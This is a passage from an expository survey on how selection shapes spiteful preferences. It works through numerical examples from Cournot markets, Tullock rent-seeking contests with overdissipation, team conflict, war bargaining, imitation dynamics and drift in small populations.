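Alger and Weibull report a result by Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo that seems to contradict this. When preferences are hidden, selfishness may be unstable in a small population, but above some population size it is stable against any type that behaves differently. In the example, that size depends on the mutant. If selfish residents keep choosing 4, a mutant with a weight of −⅓ chooses 4⅔ and gets ahead of them in pools of up to six, while a mutant with a weight of −0.01 chooses 4.02 and gets ahead in pools of up to 200. As in the three-firm markets, a larger pool weakens spite but never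 removes it.

### Rivals who commit to one action

A spiteful opponent can easily exploit a player who always gives a best reply, driving it back from 4 to 3.6. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, adds a second kind of player, which takes the same action against every opponent, and everyone knows what that action is.

In a population of players who always choose 4, a mutant with a weight of −⅓ chooses 4⅔ and earns 15.56. The mutant fails to spread because the residents earn 16 from each other. A player who always chooses 4 also fails to spread in a population with a weight of −⅓, because it earns 13.33 and the residents earn 13.5. Which population persists therefore depends on where evolution starts.

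DiGiovanni and colleagues prove, for a broad class of symmetric two-player games, that no strategy is evolutionarily stable once both kinds of player are possible. The plain Nash action and the spiteful preference are only neutrally stable, meaning some mutants can do equally well and spread by drift. A spiteful population can gradually fill with players fixed at 4.5, who earn the same 13.5. Unlike spiteful players, they do not press harder against a restrained opponent, so once they make up more than 40 per cent of the population, a player fixed at 3.75 earns more than either kind.

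Spiteful preferences are not stable if working out a best reply to each opponent lowers a player's payoff even slightly, through the extra energy or learning it takes. In the spiteful population, a player who always chooses 4.5 then gets the same 13.5 without this reduction, so that strategy spreads. Players with lower fixed actions then replace it, and the only stable strategy left is to choose 4 every time.

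When agents play many different games, a player with fixed actions needs a separate one for each game or will play some of them poorly, whereas a single spite weight yields a reasonable action in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this in simulations of ten players over 30 rounds. In each round, a player usually switched to the best reply to a randomly drawn member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. The players split their time between two versions of the game with *m* = 1 and different values of *k*.

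The penalty for working out best replies was 0.00001. The penalty for each number that a player had to store, whether a weight or a fixed action, was 0.001 or 0.002 in most runs. For comparison, two selfish players earn about 0.25 each when *k* is close to zero. The researchers set the storage penalty at roughly the lowest value that made populations almost always settle on a shared weight. The runs therefore show which weight evolves if the storage penalty is that large, but give little evidence about how often it would be that large.

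In one set of runs, *k* was 0.001 in the first game and ranged from −0.9 to 0.9 in the second. The weight had the same sign as the second game's *k* and grew with its size. When that *k* was between −0.1 and 0.1, the weight was about zero, and at −0.01 the players used one fixed action for both games.

Another set combined a game with *k* = −0.75 and a game with *k* = 0.05. Spite evolved even when the players spent little time on the first game, and its strength barely changed as that share rose above a tenth. This is because, in the payoff formula, a game's pull on the shared weight grows roughly with the square of *k*, so the first game's pull is more than a hundred times as strong as the second's. When the values were 0.5 and −0.5 and the players split their time equally, the weight was positive, because players do more in the game with positive *k* and so more is at stake there.

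With no storage cost, most populations played the Nash action in each game. At intermediate costs, they switched between selfish best replies and fixed actions. At a cost of 0.0015, all of them settled on a shared weight. When nine tenths of the games had *k* = −0.5, the total payoff at this cost was close to the lowest in any run with that mix.

A storage penalty of 0.0015 is 150 times the penalty for working out best replies, and DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may look unrealistically large. They argue that an agent incurs the penalty for being able to reason only once, but incurs a new one for each habit because it has to learn the habit and recognise when to use it. That is plausible, but they did not measure either penalty.

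Spite persists in small pools even when players have fixed actions, because Schaffer's condition applies directly to actions. In a pool of five, the stable fixed action is about 4.36, and players need no preferences to choose it.

### Mutants who cooperate with one another

Two players with a weight of −⅓ earn 13.5 each, but they would earn 18 each if both chose 3. In 1990 Arthur Robson described how mutants could gain by avoiding this waste, using what he called a secret handshake. The mutants recognise each other by a signal that residents don't notice, cooperate with each other, and behave like residents when they meet residents.

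If the mutants make up a share ε of the population, they earn 13.5(1 − ε) + 18ε on average, while the residents still earn 13.5. The mutants' advantage of 4.5ε is small while they are rare and grows as they spread.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that the same thing can happen without a secret signal if players can see each other's preferences and evolution can produce any preference over outcomes. Alger and Weibull illustrate the result with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. A mutant values mutual cooperation at 7 instead of 2 but is otherwise selfish. It defects against selfish residents because they will defect. Two mutants can cooperate, since neither would give up an outcome worth 7 to get one worth 4. They then earn 2 each, while players in every other pairing earn 1.

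Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya concluded that in symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions, only efficient play can be stable, meaning play that gives two players using the same strategy the highest payoff they can earn. This rules out wasteful spite, but it also rules out selfishness in many games, including this one, where selfish players earn 16 and cooperating mutants would earn 18 from each other.

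The argument assumes that residents behave the same way towards mutants as towards each other. Herold and Kuzmics drop this assumption by letting preferences depend on the opponent's type. In the prisoner's dilemma, residents could cooperate half the time with each other, which earns them 1.75 on average, and defect against everyone else. A mutant then earns at most 1 from residents, however it behaves towards other mutants. While mutants are rare, they meet almost only residents, so they die out even though the residents earn less than they could.

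Herold and Kuzmics prove that, if residents are hostile to outsiders, any symmetric outcome can be stable when it gives players more than the payoff they could guarantee themselves against the most hostile opponent. Residents generally must recognise outsiders nearly all the time, though less reliable recognition is enough in some games. Their spite towards outsiders reduces their own payoffs only slightly, because they rarely meet any. The result's generality makes it a strong reply to the view that selection usually removes spite, but it also weakens the model as a theory, because almost any behaviour can be stable if residents are hostile enough to everyone who differs from them.

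DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a different reply, based on a payoff penalty for complicated strategies. A mutant that treats residents one way and its own kind another needs a more complicated strategy than a player with a fixed action. In a population where everyone always plays 4, cooperating mutants gain 2ε on average, where ε is their share of the population. If their strategy lowers their payoff by 0.01, they must make up more than half a per cent of the population to come out ahead, so a single mutant or a handful in a large population will fail. This penalty protects the plain Nash action in a single game. DiGiovanni and colleagues conjecture, but do not show, that a large enough penalty would also protect a shared spite weight across many games.

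The argument is also limited in small pools. Mutants can cooperate with each other only if at least two are present. If the whole pool meets in one contest, as the three firms did, the mutants never meet apart from the residents, so any restraint they show benefits the residents too.

### When like meets like

Mutants that tend to meet each other, as relatives do, can do so even while they are rare. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied this case in a large population where preferences are hidden. Their index of assortativity σ, which also appears in the formula for visible weights, is the probability that a rare mutant meets another mutant. It meets a resident with probability 1 − σ.

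If residents choose *x* and mutants choose *y*, a mutant earns on average

(1 − σ) · π(*y*, *x*) + σ · π(*y*, *y*)

Suppose that residents want to maximise this expression. They then put a weight of 1 − σ on their own payoff and σ on the Kantian concern from the island model, which resembles Kant's rule of acting as one would want everyone to act. Alger and Weibull call such a person *homo moralis*. In equilibrium, these residents already choose the action that would be best for a rare mutant, so a mutant can do no better than they do.

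In the game with *k* = −1, the equilibrium action is 12/(3 + σ). Unrelated players choose 4. Full siblings (σ = ½) choose about 3.43 and earn 17.63, so the population moves towards restraint, the opposite of spite.

In an infinite population σ cannot fall below zero, so Alger and Weibull's result never produces spite. In a finite population σ can be negative. With σ = −¼, the value for a population of five, the formula gives an action of 4.36, the same as Schaffer's condition. Whether hidden spite evolves therefore depends on whether individuals with the same preferences meet often enough to offset the effect of a small population.

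Spite is harder to remove when opponents can see it, because assortment must also offset what a player gains when its opponent retreats. In the Bester–Güth game, removing it requires assortment σ of at least −*k*/2.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) dispute that the evolved preference is Kantian. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, they found a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's theorem in a game where two players contribute to a shared good and one player's effort partly replaces the other's. With σ = ½, Kantian residents choose 1.5 and earn 3.75, while a mutant that picks 1.45 or 1.55 at random earns about 3.7512. The theorem rules out even this small advantage. They also show that the theorem holds if the mutants that can arise are restricted in a certain way.

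Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, raise a deeper problem with Alger and Weibull's definition of stability. Under that definition, a preference is stable if it earns more than a mutant in every equilibrium. If no equilibrium exists, a preference meets this condition automatically, even though there are no equilibrium payoffs to compare. This happens in the shared-good game when one player's effort substitutes strongly enough for the other's.

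The gap closes if players can randomise, but Kantian preferences can be extended to random choices in two ways. A player can ask what would happen if the other always ended up taking the same action, or if the other used the same odds but drew separately. Under the first reading, mutants can invade Kantians whenever Kantians behave differently from ordinary altruists with a weight of σ, and in the shared-good game those altruists invade them. Under the second, no mutant can do better than the Kantians, but every equilibrium among Kantians is also an equilibrium among the altruists.

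Akdeniz and colleagues therefore doubt that selection favours morality over altruism. The distinction hardly matters for spite, because both preferences favour restraint when σ is positive. Their 2020 paper also questions how well the model fits people, who are unusually good at working out what others want. If preferences are visible, the retreat of rivals matters again.

### Which kind of spite each argument removes

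| Argument | Spite from small pools | Spite that works by being visible | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot see preferences | Remains, with weight −1/(*N* − 1) | Removed | Rivals may learn or infer preferences |
| Rivals can commit to a fixed action | Remains, as a more aggressive fixed action | Removed in a single game if thinking has any cost; otherwise it can persist | It can return across many games if separate habits are costly |
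| Mutants cooperate with one another | Remains if mutants cannot recognise each other or the whole pool meets in one contest | Removed if it is wasteful | Residents may harm all outsiders, or recognition may cost too much |
| Like meets like | Removed if assortment offsets the effect of pool size | Removed in the Bester–Güth game if σ is at least −*k*/2; weaker below that | Meetings must be assorted strongly enough |

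## How much spite selection favours in contests

Effort in a contest produces nothing and only shifts the chance of winning a prize from one player to another, whereas fishers and firms harm their rivals as a side effect of producing something. The standard contest model is simple enough to show how much spite comes from a small population and how much from visibility.

### Effort for a prize

In 1980 Tullock proposed a model of lobbyists competing for a government favour, such as a monopoly. Each of *n* players spends effort *x*ᵢ on a prize worth *V*, and player *i* wins with probability

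*p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + … + *x*ₙʳ)

Losers don't get their effort back, so a player's average material payoff is *p*ᵢ*V* − *x*ᵢ. *r* measures how decisive effort is. With *r* = 1 the contest is like a raffle with one ticket per unit of effort, so a player who puts in twice as much effort as its only rival wins two thirds of the time. With *r* = 2 it wins four fifths of the time.

An extra unit of effort raises a player's chance of winning by (*r*/*x*) · *p*(1 − *p*). A selfish player adds effort until the last unit brings in only what it costs, which means that (*r*/*x*) · *p*(1 − *p*) · *V* = 1. If everyone does the same, *p* is 1/*n* and the Nash effort is

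*x* = (*n* − 1)*rV* / *n*²

This equilibrium exists when *r* is at most *n*/(*n* − 1). With a prize of 100, *r* = 1 and two players, each spends 25 and earns 25.

Now give a player a spite weight α on each opponent's payoff. If it doesn't win, one of its opponents does, so the opponents' combined chance is 1 − *p* however many there are. The player can't control how much they spend, so the only part of its preference that affects its choice is

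(1 − α)*pV* − *x*

Spite therefore works exactly like a larger prize. A player with α = −¼ fights for 100 as a selfish player would fight for 125. Schaffer's condition for a finite pool gives a weight of −1/(*N* − 1), which turns the prize into *V* · *N*/(*N* − 1). The stable effort is larger than the Nash effort by the same factor:

*x* = [*N*/(*N* − 1)] · (*n* − 1)*rV* / *n*²

The table applies this to pairs competing for 100 with *r* = 1.

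| Pool size *N* | Stable effort | What each player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 31.25 | 18.75 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| unlimited (Nash) | 25 | 25 |

In a pool of two, a player who raises its effort from 25 to 50 reduces its own earnings from 25 to 16.7 and its rival's from 25 to 8.3. Either player can keep getting ahead by spending more until both spend 50.

### Spending more than the prize is worth

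When the whole pool meets in one contest (*n* = *N*), each player's stable effort is *rV*/*n*, so together they spend *rV* however many there are. If *r* is above 1, they spend more than the prize is worth, which economists call overdissipation. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2001) called this an "overdissipation law" in *Evolutionary Rent-Seeking*, and the result also appears in their later *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*.

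With *r* = 1.5, two spiteful players each spend 75 on a prize of 100 and lose 25 on average. Two selfish players would each spend 37.5 and earn 12.5 on average. Either spiteful player could avoid its loss by spending nothing, but it would then earn less than its rival, which would take the whole prize and earn 25.

Overdissipation requires both a small pool and decisive effort. If two players with *r* = 1.5 come from a pool of three, they spend a total of 112.5. In a pool of four they spend exactly 100, the value of the prize, and in larger pools they spend less.

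Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objects that the imitation supposedly behind this result is implausible because it can lead players to accept avoidable losses. Under Ireland's restriction, which rules out deviations that leave the deviator with a loss, the two players would stop at 50 each, where they break even.

### What the losers lose

Leininger, one of the economists behind the overdissipation result, later argued in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that it compares effort with the wrong amount. Suppose the losers have to supply the prize, as when a tariff transfers income from one group to another. Each loser then pays *V*/(*n* − 1), and the difference between winning and losing is

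*V* + *V*/(*n* − 1) = *nV*/(*n* − 1)

Selfish players in this "transfer contest" spend the same amount as players shaped by selection in a pool of *n* would spend on an ordinary prize. Because *r* is at most *n*/(*n* − 1), their total effort of *rV* never exceeds the stake of *nV*/(*n* − 1). In the example with *r* = 1.5, the two players spend 150 on a stake of 200. Leininger argues that this stake is the right one for contests in nature, where any resource that one animal wins is lost to the others.

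The argument changes the benchmark but not the behaviour. Two players who compete for an outside prize of 100 still lose 25 each, whatever the stake is called. As in Maynard Smith's contest of endurance, fierce competition does not prove spite, because selfish lobbyists spend just as much when the loser has to pay for the winner's gain.

The same substitution gives the stable behaviour as *r* grows very large and the highest effort always wins. Two selfish players competing for a prize worth 100 then choose a random effort between 0 and 100. In a pool of two, the stable range is 0 to 200. Each player's effort averages 100 and sometimes exceeds the value of the prize.

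Leininger also extends the substitution to contests of endurance like Maynard Smith's, but it fails there. Both animals bear the cost of the time until the loser quits, so the costs cancel when one animal's payoff is compared with the other's. In a pool of two, the animal that waits longer always finishes ahead by the full value of the prize, and no amount of persistence is stable. In larger pools, random waiting times with a mean of *N*/(*N* − 2) times the prize meet the condition. That mean is three times the prize in a pool of three and 1.25 times in a pool of ten.

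### Other ways to fight too hard

A player who overvalues the prize, like a spiteful one, behaves as though it were larger. In a pool of five, the stable effort is the same for a player with a spite weight of −¼, one who believes that a prize of 100 is worth 125, and one who feels only 80 per cent of the cost of effort. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) points to models in which selection works through such errors. In Karl Wärneryd's model, players underestimate costs, and in James Boudreau and Nicholas Shunda's, they overvalue the prize. Effort alone therefore can't show whether selection has produced spite or one of these errors.

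Overconfidence can also lead to overdissipation. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study players who overestimate how much their effort affects the outcome. More overconfidence raises effort when overconfidence is low relative to the number of players and lowers effort when overconfidence is high. It always increases the number of players who enter.

Players who must pay to take part in a contest can overspend even when *r* is below 1. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, first let chance decide which of *n* possible contestants take part. Those who take part spend *n*/(*n* − 1) times the Nash effort, the same multiple as when everyone competes. With random entry, expected total effort exceeds the prize only if *r* is above 1 and participation is likely enough.

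In a further version of the model, contestants choose how likely they are to enter, and entry has a fixed cost. With three possible contestants, a prize of 100, *r* = 0.75 and an entry cost of 20, the stable strategy is always to enter and spend 25. Including the entry cost, each contestant pays 45 for a one-third chance of the prize and loses 11.7 on average. If one stays out, it earns 0, but the other two then each win half the time and earn 5 on average, so it falls behind them.

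Selfish contestants facing the same entry cost would enter only some of the time, so that each breaks even on average. With these values, overdissipation occurs at entry costs between about 8.3 and 60.7. Above that range, contestants stay out so often that total spending falls below the prize.

### Visible spite between two players

The spite described so far arises only because the population is small. If rivals can also see a player's spite weight, the player might gain by deterring them from spending as much. In a two-player contest, however, a selfish rival barely changes its spending in response.

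The return on a player's effort depends on *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is ½, as it is for two equal players. Near this maximum, a small change in *p* barely changes *p*(1 − *p*). If one player raises its effort from 25 to 30, its selfish rival's best reply falls only from 25 to about 24.8. The slope of the best reply is zero when the players are equal, for any value of *r*.

Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, studied selection on preferences when *r* = 1 by matching a selfish player with one who cares only about how much more it earns than its opponent (α = −1). With a prize of 100, the spiteful player spends 44.4 and earns 22.2, while the selfish player cuts its effort to 22.2 and earns 11.1.

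The spiteful player does better than its opponent but worse than the 25 that selfish pairs earn, so its preference dies out in a large population. Being visible does reduce its loss. If the selfish opponent didn't know and kept spending 25, the spiteful player would earn only 18.9. But visibility never turns the loss into a gain, because a player whose spite makes it value the prize at (1 + *s*)*V* earns

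*V*(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s*)²

against a selfish opponent, and this is at its highest when *s* is zero.

Leininger found that selfishness is the only stable preference in an infinite population, and that in a pool of *N* the stable weight is −1/(*N* − 1). Selection on effort produces the same weight when players observe nothing. So in this contest, all the spite comes from the pool being small.

Guse and Hehenkamp (2006), in *The strategic advantage of interdependent preferences in rent-seeking contests*, found that spiteful players have an advantage in general two-player contests. Like the advantage that Koçkesen and colleagues found, this is consistent with Leininger's result if players are compared with their opponents in the same contest, where the spiteful player's 22.2 is higher than the opponent's 11.1.

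### A mixture of altruists and spiteful players

In Leininger's formulas, a player facing an opponent with a visible weight of −½ earns the most with a weight of +¼, which is mild altruism. The altruist spends less than a selfish player would, so the opponent spends less too, and the altruist saves more in spending than it loses in expected winnings. With a prize of 100, it earns 16.7, where a selfish player would earn 16. The spiteful opponent earns 33.3, and −½ is its best weight against this altruist.

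Such pairs are not stable in Leininger's model, which is solved for one preference that everybody shares. A population might instead contain both types. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, report that Konrad found a stable mixture of altruists and spiteful players in 2004, but they discount the result because his model did not allow selfish players.

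That omission matters for the pair above. If these are the only two types in a very large population, it settles at two thirds altruists and one third spiteful players, and both types earn 26.4 on average. A selfish newcomer earns 32.7 against the altruists and 16 against the spiteful players, or 27.1 on average, so selfish players spread. Once nearly everyone is selfish, neither original type can earn as much as the 25 that selfish players earn against each other.

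### Three or more players

With three equal players, each wins with probability *p* = ⅓, so *p*(1 − *p*) is no longer at its peak, which is at *p* = ½. A rival's extra effort lowers *p* further, which reduces the return on a player's own effort. Effort is now a strategic substitute, so players respond to a rival's extra effort by reducing their own.

Three selfish players competing for 100 with *r* = 1 spend 22.2 each and earn 11.1. If one is replaced by a player who cares only about its relative payoff (a weight of −½ on each opponent's payoff), and the others can see this, they cut their effort to 18.75 each. The spiteful player spends 37.5, wins half the time and earns 12.5, and the others earn 6.25 each. Unlike the spiteful player in the two-player contest, this one earns more than players in all-selfish contests, so its preference can spread in a population of any size. If its opponents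 had not seen its preference and had kept spending 22.2, it would have earned only 8.4.

The thesis *On interdependent preferences and sequential structures in rent-seeking contests* claims that players can earn more by maximising relative payoff than by maximising their own payoff. That is true of this player, but not of the one who faced a single selfish opponent.

To find the stable weight, let *Wᵢ* = (1 − αᵢ)*V* be the prize as each player feels it. In equilibrium, total effort is

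*X* = (*n* − 1) / (1/*W*₁ + … + 1/*W*ₙ)

and player *i* wins with probability 1 − *X*/*Wᵢ*. Its material payoff is therefore (1 − *X*/*Wᵢ*)(*V* − *X*). In a very large population, a weight is stable if a mutant can't raise this payoff by feeling a slightly larger or smaller prize than everybody else. Solving for that point gives

α = −(*n* − 2) / (*n*² − 2*n* + 2)

Selection favours a weight of zero with two players and −0.2 with three or four. With more players, the weight moves closer to zero, reaching about −0.1 with ten, because each player has less influence on how hard the others compete.

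In a finite population, a mutant also gains from its opponents' losses. The calculation is the same except that selection subtracts (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of an opponent's payoff from the mutant's own. For contests of three, the stable visible weight is −(*N* + 3)/(5*N* − 3).

| Pool size *N* | Weight if opponents can't see it | What each player earns | Weight if opponents can see it | What each player earns |
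|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 5.6 | −0.36 | 3.0 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 8.6 | −0.28 | 5.0 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 10.9 | −0.21 | 6.5 |
| unlimited | 0 | 11.1 | −0.20 | 6.7 |

As in the Bester–Güth game, visible preferences add no spite when the whole pool meets in one contest, but they account for nearly all the spite in a pool of 100. Leininger found that selection on preferences and selection on effort lead to the same behaviour in two-player contests, whatever the size of the pool. With three players, this is true only when the whole pool takes part or when preferences are hidden.

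Guse and Hehenkamp found that in larger contests, too, spiteful players have an advantage over opponents in the same contest. This holds whenever effort has constant or diminishing returns (*r* up to 1 in Tullock's model), and also with increasing returns if these are weak enough.

### Teams

In many contests the winners are groups. Konrad and Morath's model of group conflict has two teams of *m* players, which together make up the whole pool. Each player chooses its own effort, and a team's chance of winning is its share of total effort. Every member of the winning team receives a prize *Q*, whether or not it contributed any effort.

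A selfish player in this contest spends *Q*/(4*m*), and the stable effort in a finite pool is *Q*/(4*m* − 2). For teams of three and a prize of 100, these are 8.3 and 10. The ratio is 2*m*/(2*m* − 1), which is again *N*/(*N* − 1). The increase is no smaller even though extra effort also helps a player's teammates, who are its competitors too. The effort harms *m* rivals and helps only *m* − 1 teammates, so on balance the rest of the pool loses as much as a single opponent would.

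Konrad and Morath then ask which preferences would lead to this effort if players can't see each other's. Let *a* be the weight a player puts on each teammate's payoff and −*s* the weight it puts on each rival's. Both altruism towards teammates and spite towards rivals make a player work harder, and the stable combinations satisfy

(*m* − 1)*a* + *ms* = 1/(2*m* − 1)

For teams of three this is 2*a* + 3*s* = 0.2. Players might put a weight of 0.04 on each teammate and −0.04 on each rival, 0.1 on each teammate and 0 on each rival, or 0 on each teammate and −0.067 on each rival. More altruism goes with less spite because selection fixes only the total effort. Both weights shrink as the teams grow.

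The model shows that loyalty to one's own group combined with hostility to the opposing one can survive, but it gives no reason to expect that combination instead of spite towards everybody. Konrad and Morath present the result as an evolutionary reason why people favour their own group and dislike the opposing one, but they consider only values of *a* and *s* that are zero or positive. A weight of −0.2 on everyone, teammates included, satisfies the same equation (−0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2), and this is Schaffer's weight for a pool of six.

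### Refusing a peaceful split

Spite can also determine whether a contest takes place. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath randomly pair players from a pool of *N* and offer each pair a fixed division of a prize. If the players fight instead, they enter a contest with *r* = 1 in which each player's effort is weighted by that player's strength, *b* for one and 1 − *b* for the other.

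When selfish players fight, each spends *b*(1 − *b*) of the prize, and a player of strength *b* is left with *b*² on average. It therefore accepts any peaceful share of at least *b*². The stable strategy in a finite pool is to spend *N*/(*N* − 1) times as much in a fight and to insist on a share of at least

*b*[1 + (*N* − 2)*b*] / (*N* − 1)

Spiteful players demand more to settle than selfish players do, even though they expect a more wasteful fight. In a pool of four, two equally strong spiteful players each insist on a third of the prize, while selfish players would accept a quarter. Suppose one spiteful player is offered 30 out of 100. If it refuses, they fight and each ends up with 16.7. The refuser loses 13.3, and the other player, who would have had 70, loses 53.3. Refusing is worthwhile because the other player loses four times as much, and in a pool of four anything above three times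 is enough.

Spite also narrows the range of settlements that both sides will accept. If one player is twice as strong as the other (*b* = ⅔) and both are selfish, they will agree to any division that gives the stronger player between 44 and 89 per cent. With the spite that selection favours in a pool of four, the range is 52 to 81 per cent, so the stronger player rejects an equal split. In a pool of two, the only acceptable division gives each player a share equal to its chance of winning a fight.

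Some acceptable division therefore always exists. War breaks out in the model because chance sets the offer and the players can't change it. If they could bargain over the terms, they could avoid every fight despite their spite. Konrad and Morath's approach may still fit disputes over things that are hard to divide.

Konrad and Morath's players represent countries, which don't reproduce, so they suggest that governments might instead imitate the decision rules of more successful governments. The relevant pool is then the governments that each one watches, as with Ireland's firms. A government that watches only one rival of equal strength will insist on half the prize. In a pool of 100, a government will settle for 25.3 per cent, almost the same as a selfish one.

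## Whether populations reach the predicted outcome

Schaffer's condition picks out an output of 40 in the three-firm market because no firm can get ahead of the others by leaving it. It does not establish whether or how firms that start at 30 would reach 40. Answering that requires a model of what agents do from one period to the next.

### Copying the most successful

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most profit in the last period. Occasionally a firm picks some other output at random, either by mistake or as an experiment. Economists call a market "Walrasian" when the price equals unit cost.

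Suppose the three firms each produce 30 and earn 900. One moves to 35 by mistake. It earns 875 and the others earn 750, so they copy it, and then all three earn 525. They don't go back to 30, because under the rule they compare only the profits each firm made in the last period, not the 900 they earned before. Further mistakes take them up to 40, where they earn nothing. If one firm then drops back to 35, the price rises to 5. That firm earns 175 and the others earn 200, so it copies them and returns to 40.

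If firms never made mistakes, they would keep any output they all shared, because they would have nothing different to copy. Mistakes eventually take the market to every combination of outputs. A combination is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the market spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer.

The market spends nearly all its time at an output of 40 per firm, because a single mistake can bring it there and leaving takes two at once. If all three firms produce some other output *s* and one switches to 40, its profit is 2(40 − *s*)² higher than each of the others', so they copy it. The market can leave 40 if one firm goes up to 60 while another drops to 30. The price then falls to 10 below unit cost, and the others copy the smallest producer because it loses least. If each firm makes a mistake once in 1,000 periods, single mistakes occur every few hundred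 periods and double ones every few hundred thousand.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to other games, including contests for a prize and the use of common resources.

Copying is not essential either. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen point out that a company that fires its manager does not hire an exact copy of a more successful one. In their model, newcomers replace the worst performers and may play any strategy. For a large class of games in which everybody plays together, the stochastically stable states still satisfy Schaffer's condition, provided some strategy does.

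### What memory and reasoning change

The move from 30 to 35 spreads only because the firms forget what they earned at 30. Suppose they remember two periods instead of one, and all of them reconsider every period. After one firm moves to 35, the highest profit anyone remembers is the 900 each earned at 30, so they all go back to 30.

The same holds for every common output from 30 to 40. A firm that produces more than the others lowers its own profit, so the old output still has the highest profit that firms remember. A firm that produces less may raise its own profit, but its rivals sell more at the same price and earn even more, so the old output again has the highest remembered profit. With this much memory, a single mistake no longer moves the market from the Nash output towards the Walrasian one.

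Firms might also work out what is best for themselves, most simply by choosing their best reply to what the others produced last period. If all firms adjust at once, their output can cycle forever. For example, three firms producing 20 each would all switch to 40, then back to 20, and so on. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, proved for a market of four firms that the process reaches the Nash equilibrium if chance prevents some firms from adjusting in each period. In their simulations, it came within 1 per cent of the equilibrium after about 27 periods on average.

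Self-interested reasoning can also lead to the Walrasian outcome. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen describe work by Possajennikov and by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Ana Ania on games where an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and some total, such as market output. In these games, agents who maximise their own payoff but ignore their influence on the total typically reach Schaffer's outcome. Such agents also produce 40 in the three-firm market, so an output of 40 does not prove that any firm copied another.

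### Copying into losses

The weakness of copying is clearer in contests, where it can lead both players to lose money. In the two-player contest with *r* = 1.5 and a prize of 100, selfish players each spend 37.5 and earn 12.5. If one raises its effort to 50, it earns 10.6 and its rival earns 1.9, so the rival copies it and both break even. If one then raises its effort to 60, it loses 3.2 and its rival loses 6.8. The rival has lost more, so it copies again, and both lose 10. Copying keeps pushing effort up until each player spends 75 and loses 25.

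These avoidable losses made Sano doubt the overdissipation result. He built a dynamic model around a copying rule that he considers more plausible, and found that total effort may settle at the full value of the prize when *r* is above 1. Players would then gain nothing from the contest, but they would not keep taking part at a loss.

Ireland's restriction on loss-making deviations has a similar effect in markets, where firms end up breaking even. It does less in his contests, where the highest effort always wins, because there it rules out only efforts that are certain to lose money. This changes how players spread their efforts but not how much they lose on average.

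### Chance in small populations

When individuals copy whoever does best, even the slightest lead decides who imitates whom. Reproduction rarely follows small differences so closely, because an animal with a small advantage may die young and one with a small handicap may do well by luck. Biologists call the resulting random change in a population's make-up *drift*, and say that a type reaches *fixation* when it has replaced all others.

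The standard model is the Moran process, in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, so the population size stays constant. As *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* explains, a parameter *w* sets the strength of selection, or how much payoffs affect reproduction. At *w* = 0, payoffs have no effect, and a single mutant in a population of *N* takes over with probability 1/*N*.

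The Prisoner's Delight shows how size and selection strength combine. A spiteful player gives up *c* to destroy its partner's *b*, and in a pool of *N* its average payoff exceeds that of the others by *b*/(*N* − 1) − *c*, however many are spiteful. Let each player's chance of reproducing be proportional to e raised to the power of *w* times its payoff. The probability that one spiteful mutant takes over is then

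ρ = (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g*ᴺ), with *g* = e^(−*w*[*b*/(*N* − 1) − *c*])

The table uses *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. With these values, spite has the advantage in pools of up to five, and neither type has an advantage in a pool of six.

| Pool size *N* | Drift alone | *w* = 0.01 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 25.3% | 27.6% | 52% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.8% | 8.1% | 0.7% |
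| 25 | 4% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 3 in a billion |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 7 in a million | practically zero |

When selection is weak, the threshold at six has little effect. Spite is at a disadvantage in a pool of 25, yet at *w* = 0.01 it takes over almost as often as a neutral trait would. If mutations in both directions are rare and equally frequent, the pool is entirely spiteful about 45 per cent of the time at *w* = 0.01, 13 per cent at *w* = 0.1 and effectively never at *w* = 1. Spite can therefore be common under weak selection even when selection doesn't favour it, so finding a spiteful population is poor evidence that spite was advantageous.

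Forber and Smead (2014), in *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior*, concluded from this that the larger the benefits of cooperation, the less likely it is to evolve. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, describes Forber and Smead's model, in which an individual's payoff is its fitness. Sociable individuals give their partners a benefit *b* instead of the baseline of 1, and spiteful individuals give up *a* of their own payoff to withhold that benefit.

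Raising *b* gives spite the advantage once *b* exceeds *a*(*N* − 1) + 1. When *a* = 0.1, this threshold is 3.4 in a population of 25 and 10.9 in a population of 100. A larger *b* also makes the cost *a* trivial by comparison, which weakens selection and increases the influence of drift. Forber and Smead separated these two effects by removing the small-population advantage from the fitness formulas. Spite then evolved less often, but its chance of evolving still rose towards one half as *b* grew.

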